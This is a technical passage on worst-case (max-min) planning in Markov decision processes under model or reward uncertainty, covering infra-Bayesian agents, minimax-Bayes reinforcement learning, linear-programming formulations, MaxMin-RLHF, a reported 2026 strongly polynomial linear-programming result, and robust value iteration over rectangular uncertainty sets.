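Infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that grew out of AI safety research, uses a similar kind of set for a different reason. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and relies on one of them being true, which is hard to ensure if the world contains the agent itself and others just as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis might limit the probability that a ball drawn from an urn is red to between 0 and 0.25, without specifying where in that range it lies. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, which can't be assigned probabilities, Knightian uncertainty.

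A convex set includes every weighted average of its members. If the members are distributions over whole trajectories, adding these averages does not change a policy's worst case, because the average of two expected returns is never below the lower one. Averaging the transition probabilities, however, can create a model that is worse for the policy than either of the originals, as the three-state example will show.

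### The order of moves

In the table of policies A and B, committing first guaranteed 30, while learning the model first guaranteed 70. Committing first can never do better. Write $J(\pi,P)$ for the expected return $\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[R]$. For any policy $\pi$ and any model $P$,

$$\min_{P'} J(\pi,P') \;\le\; J(\pi,P) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',P)$$

The left side does not depend on $P$ and the right side does not depend on $\pi$. The inequality must therefore still hold for the policy that makes the left side highest and the model that makes the right side lowest:

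$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P} J(\pi,P) \;\le\; \min_{P} \max_{\pi} J(\pi,P)$$

Randomising between policies can narrow the gap. Policy A has expected returns of 100 and 0 under models 1 and 2, and policy B has 30 and 70. If the agent plays A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, its expected return is $30 + 70x$ under model 1 and $70 - 70x$ under model 2. The first rises with $x$ and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $x = 2/7$, where both are 50.

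To check that no other mixture does better, suppose the model is also random, with probability $q$ of being model 1. A then averages $100q$ and B averages $70 - 40q$. At $q = 1/2$ both average 50, so every mixture of them does too. A mixture's worst case cannot exceed its average, so none can guarantee more than 50. Statisticians call a prior least favourable if it minimises the best achievable average. Here that prior puts probability one half on each model.

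Knowing the least favourable prior is not enough to find the max-min policy. When the prior puts probability one half on each model, always playing A does as well as any other policy, but its worst-case expected return is 0. The max-min policy is only one of many mixtures that do equally well against this prior.

The guarantee of 50 is also an average over the agent's own coin toss. Once the coin has selected A, the expected return under model 2 is 0. The mixture therefore protects the agent only if nature chooses the model without seeing the result of the toss. This is a fair assumption when "nature" stands for the agent's ignorance of the true model, but not when it stands for a rival who can react. Grand-Clément adds that in healthcare, for example, a randomised treatment rule may be hard to explain to practitioners.

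### Least favourable priors and hidden models

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the gap closes completely in a much wider class of problems. Their result covers finitely many models with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and runs of fixed length. The policy must be free to use memory and randomness. Under these conditions

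$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P} J(\pi,P) \;=\; \min_{\beta} \max_{\pi} \sum_{P} \beta(P)\, J(\pi,P)$$

where $\beta$ is a prior, meaning a probability for each model.

The proof turns the problem into a larger version of the table. First, it makes no difference whether nature responds to a policy with a single model or with a prior, because the average return over models is never below the lowest return. Second, a policy that randomises at every step is equivalent to one that draws a complete deterministic plan at the start. A plan specifies an action for every possible history, and a run of fixed length has only finitely many plans. The expected returns therefore form a table with one row for each plan and one column for each model. The agent chooses probabilities for the rows and nature for the columns. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves does not matter in such a game.

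The inner maximum on the right-hand side is the Bayes-optimal value for the prior $\beta$. It is the highest average return the agent can get if someone draws the model from $\beta$ once, before the run, and hides it from the agent. The max-min value is the lowest Bayes-optimal value over all priors.

This is part of why planning for the worst model is hard. A planner that searches over priors has to solve a hidden-model problem for each prior it tries. In such a problem, a good action may earn little now but show which model is in force, so the planner has to consider histories as well as states. Grand-Clément notes that the problem is in general intractable even with two models and a known prior.

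The number of plans grows quickly with the number of decisions. With two states, two actions and one decision at a fixed starting state, there are two plans. With five decisions, the agent can face 31 different sequences of states, and each needs an action, so there are $2^{31}$ plans, or about two billion. A deterministic policy without memory assigns one action to each of the two states, so there are only four such policies.

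Kleine Buening and colleagues used a cutting-plane method that finds the least favourable prior efficiently if the runs are short enough for a computer to find the Bayes-optimal policy for any given prior. Each step tries a prior, finds the best policy for it, and rules out every prior against which that policy does even better. In the table of A and B, suppose the first guess is $q = 0.7$. A is then the better policy with an average of 70, and it averages more than 70 for every higher $q$, so the least favourable prior must be lower. At $q = 0.35$, B is the better policy with an average of 56, and it averages more than 56 for every lower $q$, so the least favourable prior must lie between 0.35 and 0.7. With more models, each step discards at least a third of the remaining priors with high probability.

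Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this method to regret, which here means the shortfall from the best policy for the true model. They avoided return because, if the set is large enough, the worst case is a model in which all rewards are zero, and then every policy is equally good. Regret ignores losses that no policy could have prevented. The two criteria can select different policies. In the table, A has a regret of 0 under model 1 and 70 under model 2, while B has 70 and 0. Playing each with probability 1/2 minimises worst-case regret, whereas playing A with probability 2/7 maximises worst-case return.

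In their experiments on five sets of 16 random models, the minimax-regret policy had a clearly lower worst-case regret than the policy that is optimal if all 16 models are equally likely. In bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" with unknown payoffs, the worst priors they found treated all the arms alike, so the agent began with no hint about which was best. For an infinite set of models with five states and runs of 1,000 steps, they had to use gradient steps that have no guarantee. The resulting policy was still the most robust of the three they compared across six priors.

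### When a policy needs memory

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. This is no longer true with several possible models, because past transitions are evidence about the model.

Grand-Clément demonstrates this with the three-state example and an uncertainty set of only two models, $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. If $p = 1$, action $a_1$ always leads to G and $a_2$ always leads to B. If $p = 0$, it is the other way round. The agent visits G or B on every odd-numbered step, and a policy that always reached G would earn

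$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

A policy without memory takes $a_1$ with some fixed probability $x$ each time it is at the start. It earns a fraction $x$ of this sum if $p = 1$ and a fraction $1 - x$ if $p = 0$. The best choice is $x = 1/2$, with a worst-case expected return of

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma^2)}$$

A policy with memory can do much better. It tosses a fair coin for the first action and looks at the result. If the action led to G, the policy repeats it for ever, and if it led to B, the policy switches to the other action for ever. Only the first visit is left to chance, so under either model the expected return is

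$$\frac{\gamma}{2} + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the policy without memory earns about 2.37 and the one with memory earns about 4.29. An agent that knew the model from the beginning would earn 4.74.

The best possible guarantee is 4.29. Under the least favourable prior, which gives each model probability one half, a policy can reach G on at most half of first visits and at best on every later visit, so its average return is at most 4.29. Most of the gain comes from memory, since a policy that always starts with $a_1$ and then learns from the result still guarantees about 3.84.

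Two changes to the set-up remove the advantage of memory. The first is to let nature pick a new value of $p$ before every visit to the start. Past visits then give no information about the next one, and Grand-Clément shows that the best policy is to toss a fair coin every time, which earns 2.37. The second is to allow any $p$ from 0 to 1 instead of only the two original models. Nature can then choose $p = 1/2$, under which both actions lead to G half the time, so there is nothing to learn and every policy earns 2.37. This model is the average of the two original ones, but the policy with memory does far worse under it than under either of them.

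A designer should therefore ask whether the unknown model stays fixed. A policy with memory can exploit the fact that a machine's unknown fault rate is constant, but if conditions drift, a policy that relies on its early observations may have no guarantee.

If a small loss is acceptable, the policy needs memory for only a finite number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the return, so a policy can use its history for 66 steps and then act without using it. The required number of steps grows without limit as the acceptable loss approaches zero.

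### Why the starting state matters

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal for every starting state. Grand-Clément gives an example with an uncertain model in which no policy, even one that uses memory, is optimal for every starting state. The discount factor is 0, so only the first action counts. The run starts in state $s_0$ or state $s_1$, and the same unknown number $p$, from 0 to 1, affects both.

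- In $s_0$, one action has an expected reward of $1 - p$ and the other always loses 1, so the agent should take the first.
- In $s_1$, a safe action has a reward of 0, and a gamble has an expected reward of $2p - 1$.

The only real decision is how often to gamble in $s_1$. The table gives the worst-case expected return for two ways of starting the run.

| Policy in $s_1$ | Run starts in $s_1$ | Fair coin decides between $s_0$ and $s_1$ |
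|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble half the time | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always gamble | −1 | 0 |

If the run certainly starts in $s_1$, nature can set $p = 0$ and make the gamble lose, so the agent should play safe. If a coin decides, a low $p$ hurts the gamble but raises the reward in $s_0$, and a high $p$ does the opposite. Gambling half the time balances the two effects exactly:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

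whatever $p$ is. The gamble works as a hedge against a bad $p$ in $s_0$. It is worth having only if the run might have started there. (The conflict would disappear if nature could choose $p$ separately in each state, which is the idea behind rectangular sets.)

An agent can therefore also have a reason to abandon its own plan. Suppose it plans for the coin toss, starts the run and finds itself in $s_1$. If it then replans for a run that starts in $s_1$, it will play safe, and an agent that always does this guarantees 0 instead of 0.25.

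### An infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule designed to prevent such changes of plan. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built it into a working agent, which they presented in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) as the first of its kind.

The agent's beliefs consist of a set of "affine measures". Each one combines a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and gives a return function $f$ the value

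$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

The agent scores each policy by its lowest value over the set and chooses the policy with the highest score. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes them from $\mu$ but adds to $b$ the expected return they would have brought. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent that sees it is in $s_1$ would record, for each value of $p$, an offset of $(1-p)/2$ for the run that might have started in $s_0$. Gambling half the time then still has a value of 1/4 for every $p$, so the agent keeps to its plan.

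The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. If the designer has probabilities for them, the agent takes a weighted average, as a Bayesian would. If not, the agent keeps them as separate members of the set and judges each policy by its minimum expected return over the set. When the set contains a single affine measure, taking the minimum has no effect, and in four test problems the agent's results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent. To reduce computation, the program stores only the corner points of the set, since the minimum always occurs at one of them.

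The first test of the minimum itself was a bandit with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if arm 1 keeps giving rewards more often, for the same reason that memory was useless when nature could change $p$ at every visit.

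This agent had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but their priors put all the probability on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled arm 2. The test therefore shows that a bad prior can mislead a Bayesian agent and that the infra-Bayesian agent does not need a prior here, but it does not show that sensible Bayesian agents do worse.

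The second test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. One box always contains 1 dollar. A second box contains 10 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the second box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking only the second box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested. The robust MDP objective does not cover this problem, because it assumes the same uncertainty set for every policy, whereas the contents of the second box depend on the policy. However, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test provides little evidence about how it copes with uncertainty.

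The third test measured how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. One of two arms gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000, while in a "safe" world there is no such penalty. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

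| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior, because it avoided the better arm almost every time. This is the same trade-off as between policies A and B. The agent's caution raises regret by about 39 in a mostly safe setting and lowers it by about 600 in a mostly risky one, but the reduction appears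 only in comparison with an agent whose prior is wrong by a factor of 99.

The agent handles only problems with a single state, a finite number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. Its regret still grows linearly with the number of steps. Aryal and colleagues leave problems with many steps to future work.

*Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, describes a proposal to use worst-case expectations of this kind on a much larger scale. The proposal, called the Open Agency Architecture, is to train an AI system inside a detailed simulation of the world and formally verify its behaviour there, using infra-Bayesian methods to cover scientific theories to which nobody can assign probabilities. Kolly and Segerie objected that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever run an infra-Bayesian simulation, let alone one of that size.

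## When only the reward is uncertain

Sometimes the designer knows how the environment behaves but not exactly what to reward. The maker of a cleaning robot may have an accurate map of the building but no exact figure for how bad it is to scratch the floor. The inner minimum then ranges over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, while the model $P$ stays fixed:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

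This problem is much easier than the one with an uncertain model, because the reward function doesn't affect which states a given policy visits.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

$$d(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

In the three-state example with $p = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always takes $a_1$ has an occupancy of 5.26 in the start state, 3.79 in G and 0.95 in B. The occupancies sum to 10 for every policy, because the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

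The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum of $\Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, where $r(s,a)$ is the reward averaged over next states. Discounting each step, adding the steps up and collecting the terms for each pair gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[R] = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

In the example, only G gives a reward, so the expected return is 3.79. If each visit to B also gave a reward of $-2$, the expected return would be $3.79 - 2 \times 0.95 = 1.89$. The occupancy measure stays the same, so there is no need to run the policy again.

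The return is linear in $d$, but not in the policy's action probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example in which two routes lead to a good state. A policy that always takes action 1 reaches that state, and so does one that always takes action 2. A policy that tosses a coin between the two actions at every state ends up in a bad state half the time. Averaging the occupancy measures of the first two policies instead gives a policy that tosses a coin only at the fork and then follows the chosen route to the good state.

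### The linear programme

A table of numbers is an occupancy measure only if the time spent in each state matches the arrivals there. For every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\, d(s,a)$$

These are the flow constraints. At the start of the three-state example, they require $1 + 0.9 \times (3.79 + 0.95)$, which is indeed 5.26. Conversely, any non-negative $d$ that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy measure of a policy, which chooses $a$ in state $s$ with probability

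$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_b d(s,b)}$$

and may do anything in states it never visits. The standard problem is therefore to maximise $\sum d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all non-negative $d$ that satisfy the flow constraints. This is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear in the variables.

Now suppose there are $m$ possible reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_m$. The max-min problem needs one more variable, $t$:

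$$\max_{d,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ge t \;\text{ for every } i$$

together with the flow constraints and $d \ge 0$. For any given $d$, the largest permitted $t$ is the lowest of the $m$ expected returns, so maximising $t$ maximises the worst case. The programme is still linear, because each $r_i$ is a list of known coefficients. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 reward functions, it has 401 variables, 100 equations and 10 inequalities besides $d \ge 0$.

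The solution may be a randomised policy. For example, if the two columns in the table of policies A and B are reward functions instead of models, the solution plays A with probability 2/7 and B otherwise, which guarantees an expected return of 50. Little randomisation is needed, because there is always an optimal policy that uses at most $m-1$ more actions, counted over all the states it visits, than a deterministic policy would.

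Memory gives no advantage here, although it helped a lot in the previous section. A policy with memory also has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints, so some policy without memory has the same expected return under every reward function. This assumes that the agent cannot see its rewards during the run. If it could, it might work out which reward function was the true one and adapt its behaviour.

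A prior $\beta$ over reward functions gives an ordinary MDP whose reward is the average $\sum_i \beta_i r_i$, whereas a prior over models gives a hidden-model problem. Nature's least favourable prior is therefore equivalent to a single reward function, and the order of moves makes no difference if the set of reward functions contains all such averages.

Some infinite sets of reward functions are just as manageable. If each $r(s,a)$ may lie anywhere in its own interval, the worst case is always the lower end of every interval, because no occupancy is negative, and the result is an ordinary MDP with pessimistic rewards. If linear inequalities jointly constrain the rewards of different pairs, the worst case depends on the policy. But every linear minimisation problem with a finite optimum has a dual, which is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Replacing the inner minimisation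 with its dual turns the whole problem into a single maximisation, which is again a linear programme.

### Why the argument fails for an uncertain model

The flow constraints contain $P$, so each model has its own set of feasible occupancy measures. In the three-state example, no single $d$ describes the policy of always taking $a_1$ under both models, because the occupancy of G is 3.79 if $p = 0.8$ and 1.42 if $p = 0.3$.

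One could give each model its own copy, $d_1$ and $d_2$, but both copies must come from the same policy. This requires

$$d_1(s,a) \sum_b d_2(s,b) = d_2(s,a) \sum_b d_1(s,b)$$

for every pair, and these equations multiply variables together, so the programme is no longer linear. Leaving them out would let the agent use a different policy for each model. For policies A and B that would give 70, the value for an agent that learns the model before choosing, which no real policy can guarantee. A problem in which both the rewards and the model are uncertain inherits this difficulty.

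### Rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, obtain the set of rewards from demonstrations. They assume that an expert's policy has an expected return within $\epsilon$ of the best possible under the true reward. The uncertainty set then contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return.

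In their example there are two routes and two basic reward functions.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With $\epsilon = 25$, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice, since the top route is best under reward 1 and only 20 short of the best under reward 2. The max-min policy takes the bottom route. Apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's under every basic reward, takes the top route because the bottom one returns 10 less than the top one under reward 1.

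The bottom route is strictly better for any $\epsilon$ above zero, and the two routes tie at zero. This is because the set also contains weighted averages of the two rewards. If $\epsilon$ is below 20, reward 2 itself drops out, but under some of the remaining averages the top route earns only $90 - \epsilon$.

For larger problems, Huang and colleagues assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, with unknown weights $w$. A policy's expected return is then $\mu \cdot w$, where $\mu$ lists the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. They maximise $z$ subject to $z \le \mu \cdot w$ for every consistent $w$. This is again a linear programme, but it has infinitely many constraints and no explicit list of the $\mu$ that policies can achieve.

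The ellipsoid method can solve such a programme without a list of constraints. It keeps a region that must contain the solution, tests the point at its centre, and uses a violated constraint to cut part of the region away. All it needs is a procedure, called a separation oracle, that either accepts a proposed point or returns a constraint that the point violates. Huang and colleagues build theirs from an ordinary MDP solver:

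1. To check a proposed $w$, run the solver on that reward. If the best policy beats the expert by more than $\epsilon$, reject $w$ and return the inequality it violates.
2. To check whether some policy achieves a proposed $\mu$, use a classical theorem that separating points from a set is about as hard as maximising linear functions over it. Here, maximising a linear function means solving an MDP.
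3. To check a proposed $z$, find the consistent $w$ that is worst for $\mu$. If $z$ is more than $\mu \cdot w$, return the constraint $z \le \mu \cdot w$.

The optimal $\mu$ is a weighted average of the feature totals of policies that the solver has already produced. The agent draws one of these policies at random, using the weights as probabilities, and follows it. Huang and colleagues prove that the procedure takes polynomial time if the MDP solver is exact and runs in polynomial time, and the reward set has a polynomial-time separation oracle.

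The ellipsoid runs are nested, which makes the method slow in practice, so Huang and colleagues also give an approximate algorithm that treats the problem as a repeated game and calls the MDP solver once per round. After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1 - 2\xi$, its worst-case return is within

$$\frac{k^2\big(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the best possible. With ten features and $\xi = 0.05$, the formula promises a shortfall below 1 only after about 1.7 million rounds, although the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

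If the transition probabilities are available as a table, there is a more direct method. A reward is consistent exactly when there are state values $v$ that satisfy

$$v(s) \ge w \cdot \phi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

for every $s$ and $a$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features, and whose average over starting states is at most the expert's return plus $\epsilon$. These conditions are linear in $w$ and $v$ together, so taking the dual again gives one ordinary linear programme. The advantage of the method based on a solver is that it also works when nobody has written the model down.

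Experts from different environments can contribute to the same reward set if the environments share the same features, and the agent can use that set in a new environment. Huang and colleagues criticise robust MDPs for producing very pessimistic policies, but their own reward set can also lead to pessimistic policies. If a feature never occurred in the experts' environments, no demonstration restricts its weight, so the worst case is the lowest weight allowed. The agent therefore avoids the feature even though it might be valuable.

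### Rewards of different groups of people

The same objective appears in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. If people disagree, a single reward model tends to follow the majority. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, instead uses a separate reward for each group of people and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards.

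Suppose the columns in the table of policies A and B represent two groups, with 80% and 20% of the users. The average again favours A and max-min favours B, but taking the minimum is now a judgement about fairness rather than a response to uncertainty, because each reward is correct for one of the groups. The designer could still need the minimum even if the groups' exact sizes were known, whereas a known prior might make it unnecessary when the reward is uncertain.

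Max-min also requires the groups' rewards to be comparable. Comparisons between answers show only differences in reward, so adding 100 to all of the second group's rewards would fit its choices equally well. Policy A's scores for the two groups would change from 100 and 0 to 100 and 100, and policy B's from 30 and 70 to 30 and 170, so max-min would choose A instead of B. The average would rank the policies as before, because both gain the same amount. The designer has to choose a zero point for each group, such as the reward of the model's answers before training, and that choice can determine which policy max-min chooses.

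Text generation fits the assumption of a known model unusually well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. But the linear programme is too large to solve, because it needs variables for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Developers instead adjust the parameters of a neural network, and the return is not a linear function of those parameters.

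### The linear-programming result of November 2026

Linear programmes have been solvable in polynomial time since Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979, but the number of arithmetic operations in that method can grow with the number of digits in the data. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in a strongly polynomial algorithm, this number depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. On 20 October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still described the search for such an algorithm as an outstanding open question. On 24 November, OpenAI released a paper presenting one. The proof checker Lean has verified the paper's key claims, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

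The two main types of older methods could not have produced this result. Dadush and colleagues cite proofs that path-following interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the feasible region, cannot be strongly polynomial in general. The traditional simplex method moves from corner to corner along the region's edges, and OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on the same day, shows that the shortest such path can be too long for a strongly polynomial method.

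For the standard MDP with a fixed discount factor, the new algorithm changes little. Ye (2005), in *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem*, had already given a strongly polynomial method, which takes on the order of

$$n^4\Big(\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \log n\Big)$$

operations, where $n$ measures the size of the problem. *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* later proved the same property for two classic algorithms, again with a fixed discount factor. The logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is only 2.3 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 13.8 at $\gamma = 0.999999$. But a discount factor written with $L$ binary digits can be as close to 1 as $2^{-L}$, and the term then grows in proportion to $L$. *The Simplex Method is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* removed this dependence for MDPs without randomness in their transitions. The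 new algorithm removes it for all discounted MDPs, because it applies to every linear programme.

The gain is larger for the max-min problem with a list of reward functions. Dadush and colleagues place discounted MDPs in a class of programmes whose corner solutions have non-zero entries within a limited range, but the extra reward constraints can take a programme out of that class. For example, if one policy earns 100 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, and another earns 0 and a billion, the max-min mixture plays the second policy with a probability of about $10^{-7}$. More extreme rewards make this probability even smaller. The new algorithm covers this programme too, so the number of operations needed to find an exact max-min policy no longer depends on how many digits the rewards have.

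The number of operations still grows with the number of states, so the algorithm remains impractical for language models. It also does not apply directly to an uncertain model, because that problem is not a linear programme. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. These games are closer to the uncertain-model problem because an opponent can influence where the agent goes.

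## When the worst case can be computed state by state

Planning in an ordinary MDP is easy because the value of each state can be computed from the values of its possible next states. A robust MDP keeps this advantage if nature can choose each state's transition probabilities independently of those of other states.

### The Bellman recursion with one model and with many

The ordinary planning recursion described earlier, which averages over next states, is called the Bellman equation. For a known model $P$ and state values $v$, it reads

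$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Value iteration solves this equation by starting with a guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly computing the right-hand side. Computing it once for one state is called a backup.

With an uncertainty set, putting a minimum over models inside the recursion's maximum allows a different worst-case model in each state, even though a single model must apply in all of them. In the earlier example with the starting states $s_0$ and $s_1$, the same $p$ determines the reward of $1-p$ in $s_0$ and the gamble's reward of $2p-1$ in $s_1$. The recursion uses $p = 1$ in $s_0$ and $p = 0$ in $s_1$, where the agent then plays safe, so it gives both states a value of 0. If a fair coin decides the starting state, the recursion therefore gives an overall value of 0, although gambling half the time in $s_1$ guarantees an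 expected return of 0.25.

The recursion can underestimate the worst-case expected return but never overestimate it. The set in which nature picks a separate model for each state contains the original set, so its worst case is at least as bad.

### Two kinds of rectangular set

The recursion is exact if the uncertainty set already allows nature to choose separately. Such a set is called rectangular, because in a rectangle every permitted $x$ can occur with every permitted $y$. There are two main forms:

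- In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state. The set is a product $\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$, where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the possible transition probabilities for all the actions in state $s$.
- In an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state-action pair, so $\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$.

Under Grand-Clément's test, a set of models is s-rectangular if combining any two of its models state by state always produces another model in the set. The combined model copies the probabilities for some states from one model and for the remaining states from the other.

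Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the reverse is not true. Suppose $p$ in the three-state example can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The set is s-rectangular because only the transitions out of the starting state are uncertain. It is not sa-rectangular, because action $a_1$ leads to G with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$, so nature cannot make one action worse without making the other better. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches G with probability 0.5 whatever $p$ is. If nature could choose a different $p$ for each action, it would pick 0.3 for $a_1$ and 0.8 for $a_2$. The actions would then reach G with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and the highest probability the agent could guarantee would be 0.3.

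The form of the uncertainty set often follows from how the designer describes the estimation error. A separate margin for every transition probability gives an sa-rectangular set, while a single error budget shared by all the actions in a state gives an s-rectangular one.

### The robust Bellman equation

Satia and Lave used sa-rectangular sets as early as 1973. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the theory around what is now called the robust Bellman equation:

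$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

If each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. If it contains every distribution over the possible next states, nature can always pick the worst next state, and the equation becomes the worst-path recursion.

For an s-rectangular set, nature chooses for all the actions in a state together, so the agent may need to randomise:

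$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)} \; \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Separate minima now give the true worst case. Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed memoryless policy, finding the worst model is an ordinary MDP in which nature is the decision-maker. Nature's actions in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state, so nature has an optimal plan that assigns one member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ to each state. Because the set is rectangular, these choices together form a model that belongs to it.

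### Robust value iteration

For an sa-rectangular set, the algorithm is as follows:

1. Give every state a value of 0.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that gives the lowest expected total of reward and discounted next-state value.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these minima over its actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change. The policy then takes, in each state, the action with the highest minimum.

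For example, suppose an action can lead to three states with current values of 10, 6 and 0, and the estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected next-state value is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 0 = 6.8$$

Suppose the set contains every distribution within an L1 distance of 0.2 from the estimate, so the absolute changes in the three probabilities add up to at most 0.2. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so any increase needs an equal decrease elsewhere, and at most 0.1 of probability can move between states. The expected value falls most when this 0.1 moves from the best state to the worst. The probabilities then become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 5.8.

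With an immediate reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robust backup gives $1 + 0.9 \times 5.8 = 6.22$, compared with 7.12 for the ordinary one. A second action with the same reward that led with certainty to a state worth 6 would rank above the first action under the robust backup but below it under the ordinary one.

A larger budget makes the computation no harder. Nature takes probability from the best state until it is empty, then from the next best, and moves it all to the worst state. With a budget of 1.2, it moves 0.5 from the state worth 10 and 0.1 from the state worth 6, which leaves an expected value of 1.2. With a budget of 1.6 or more, all the probability ends up on the state worth 0.

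### Why it converges

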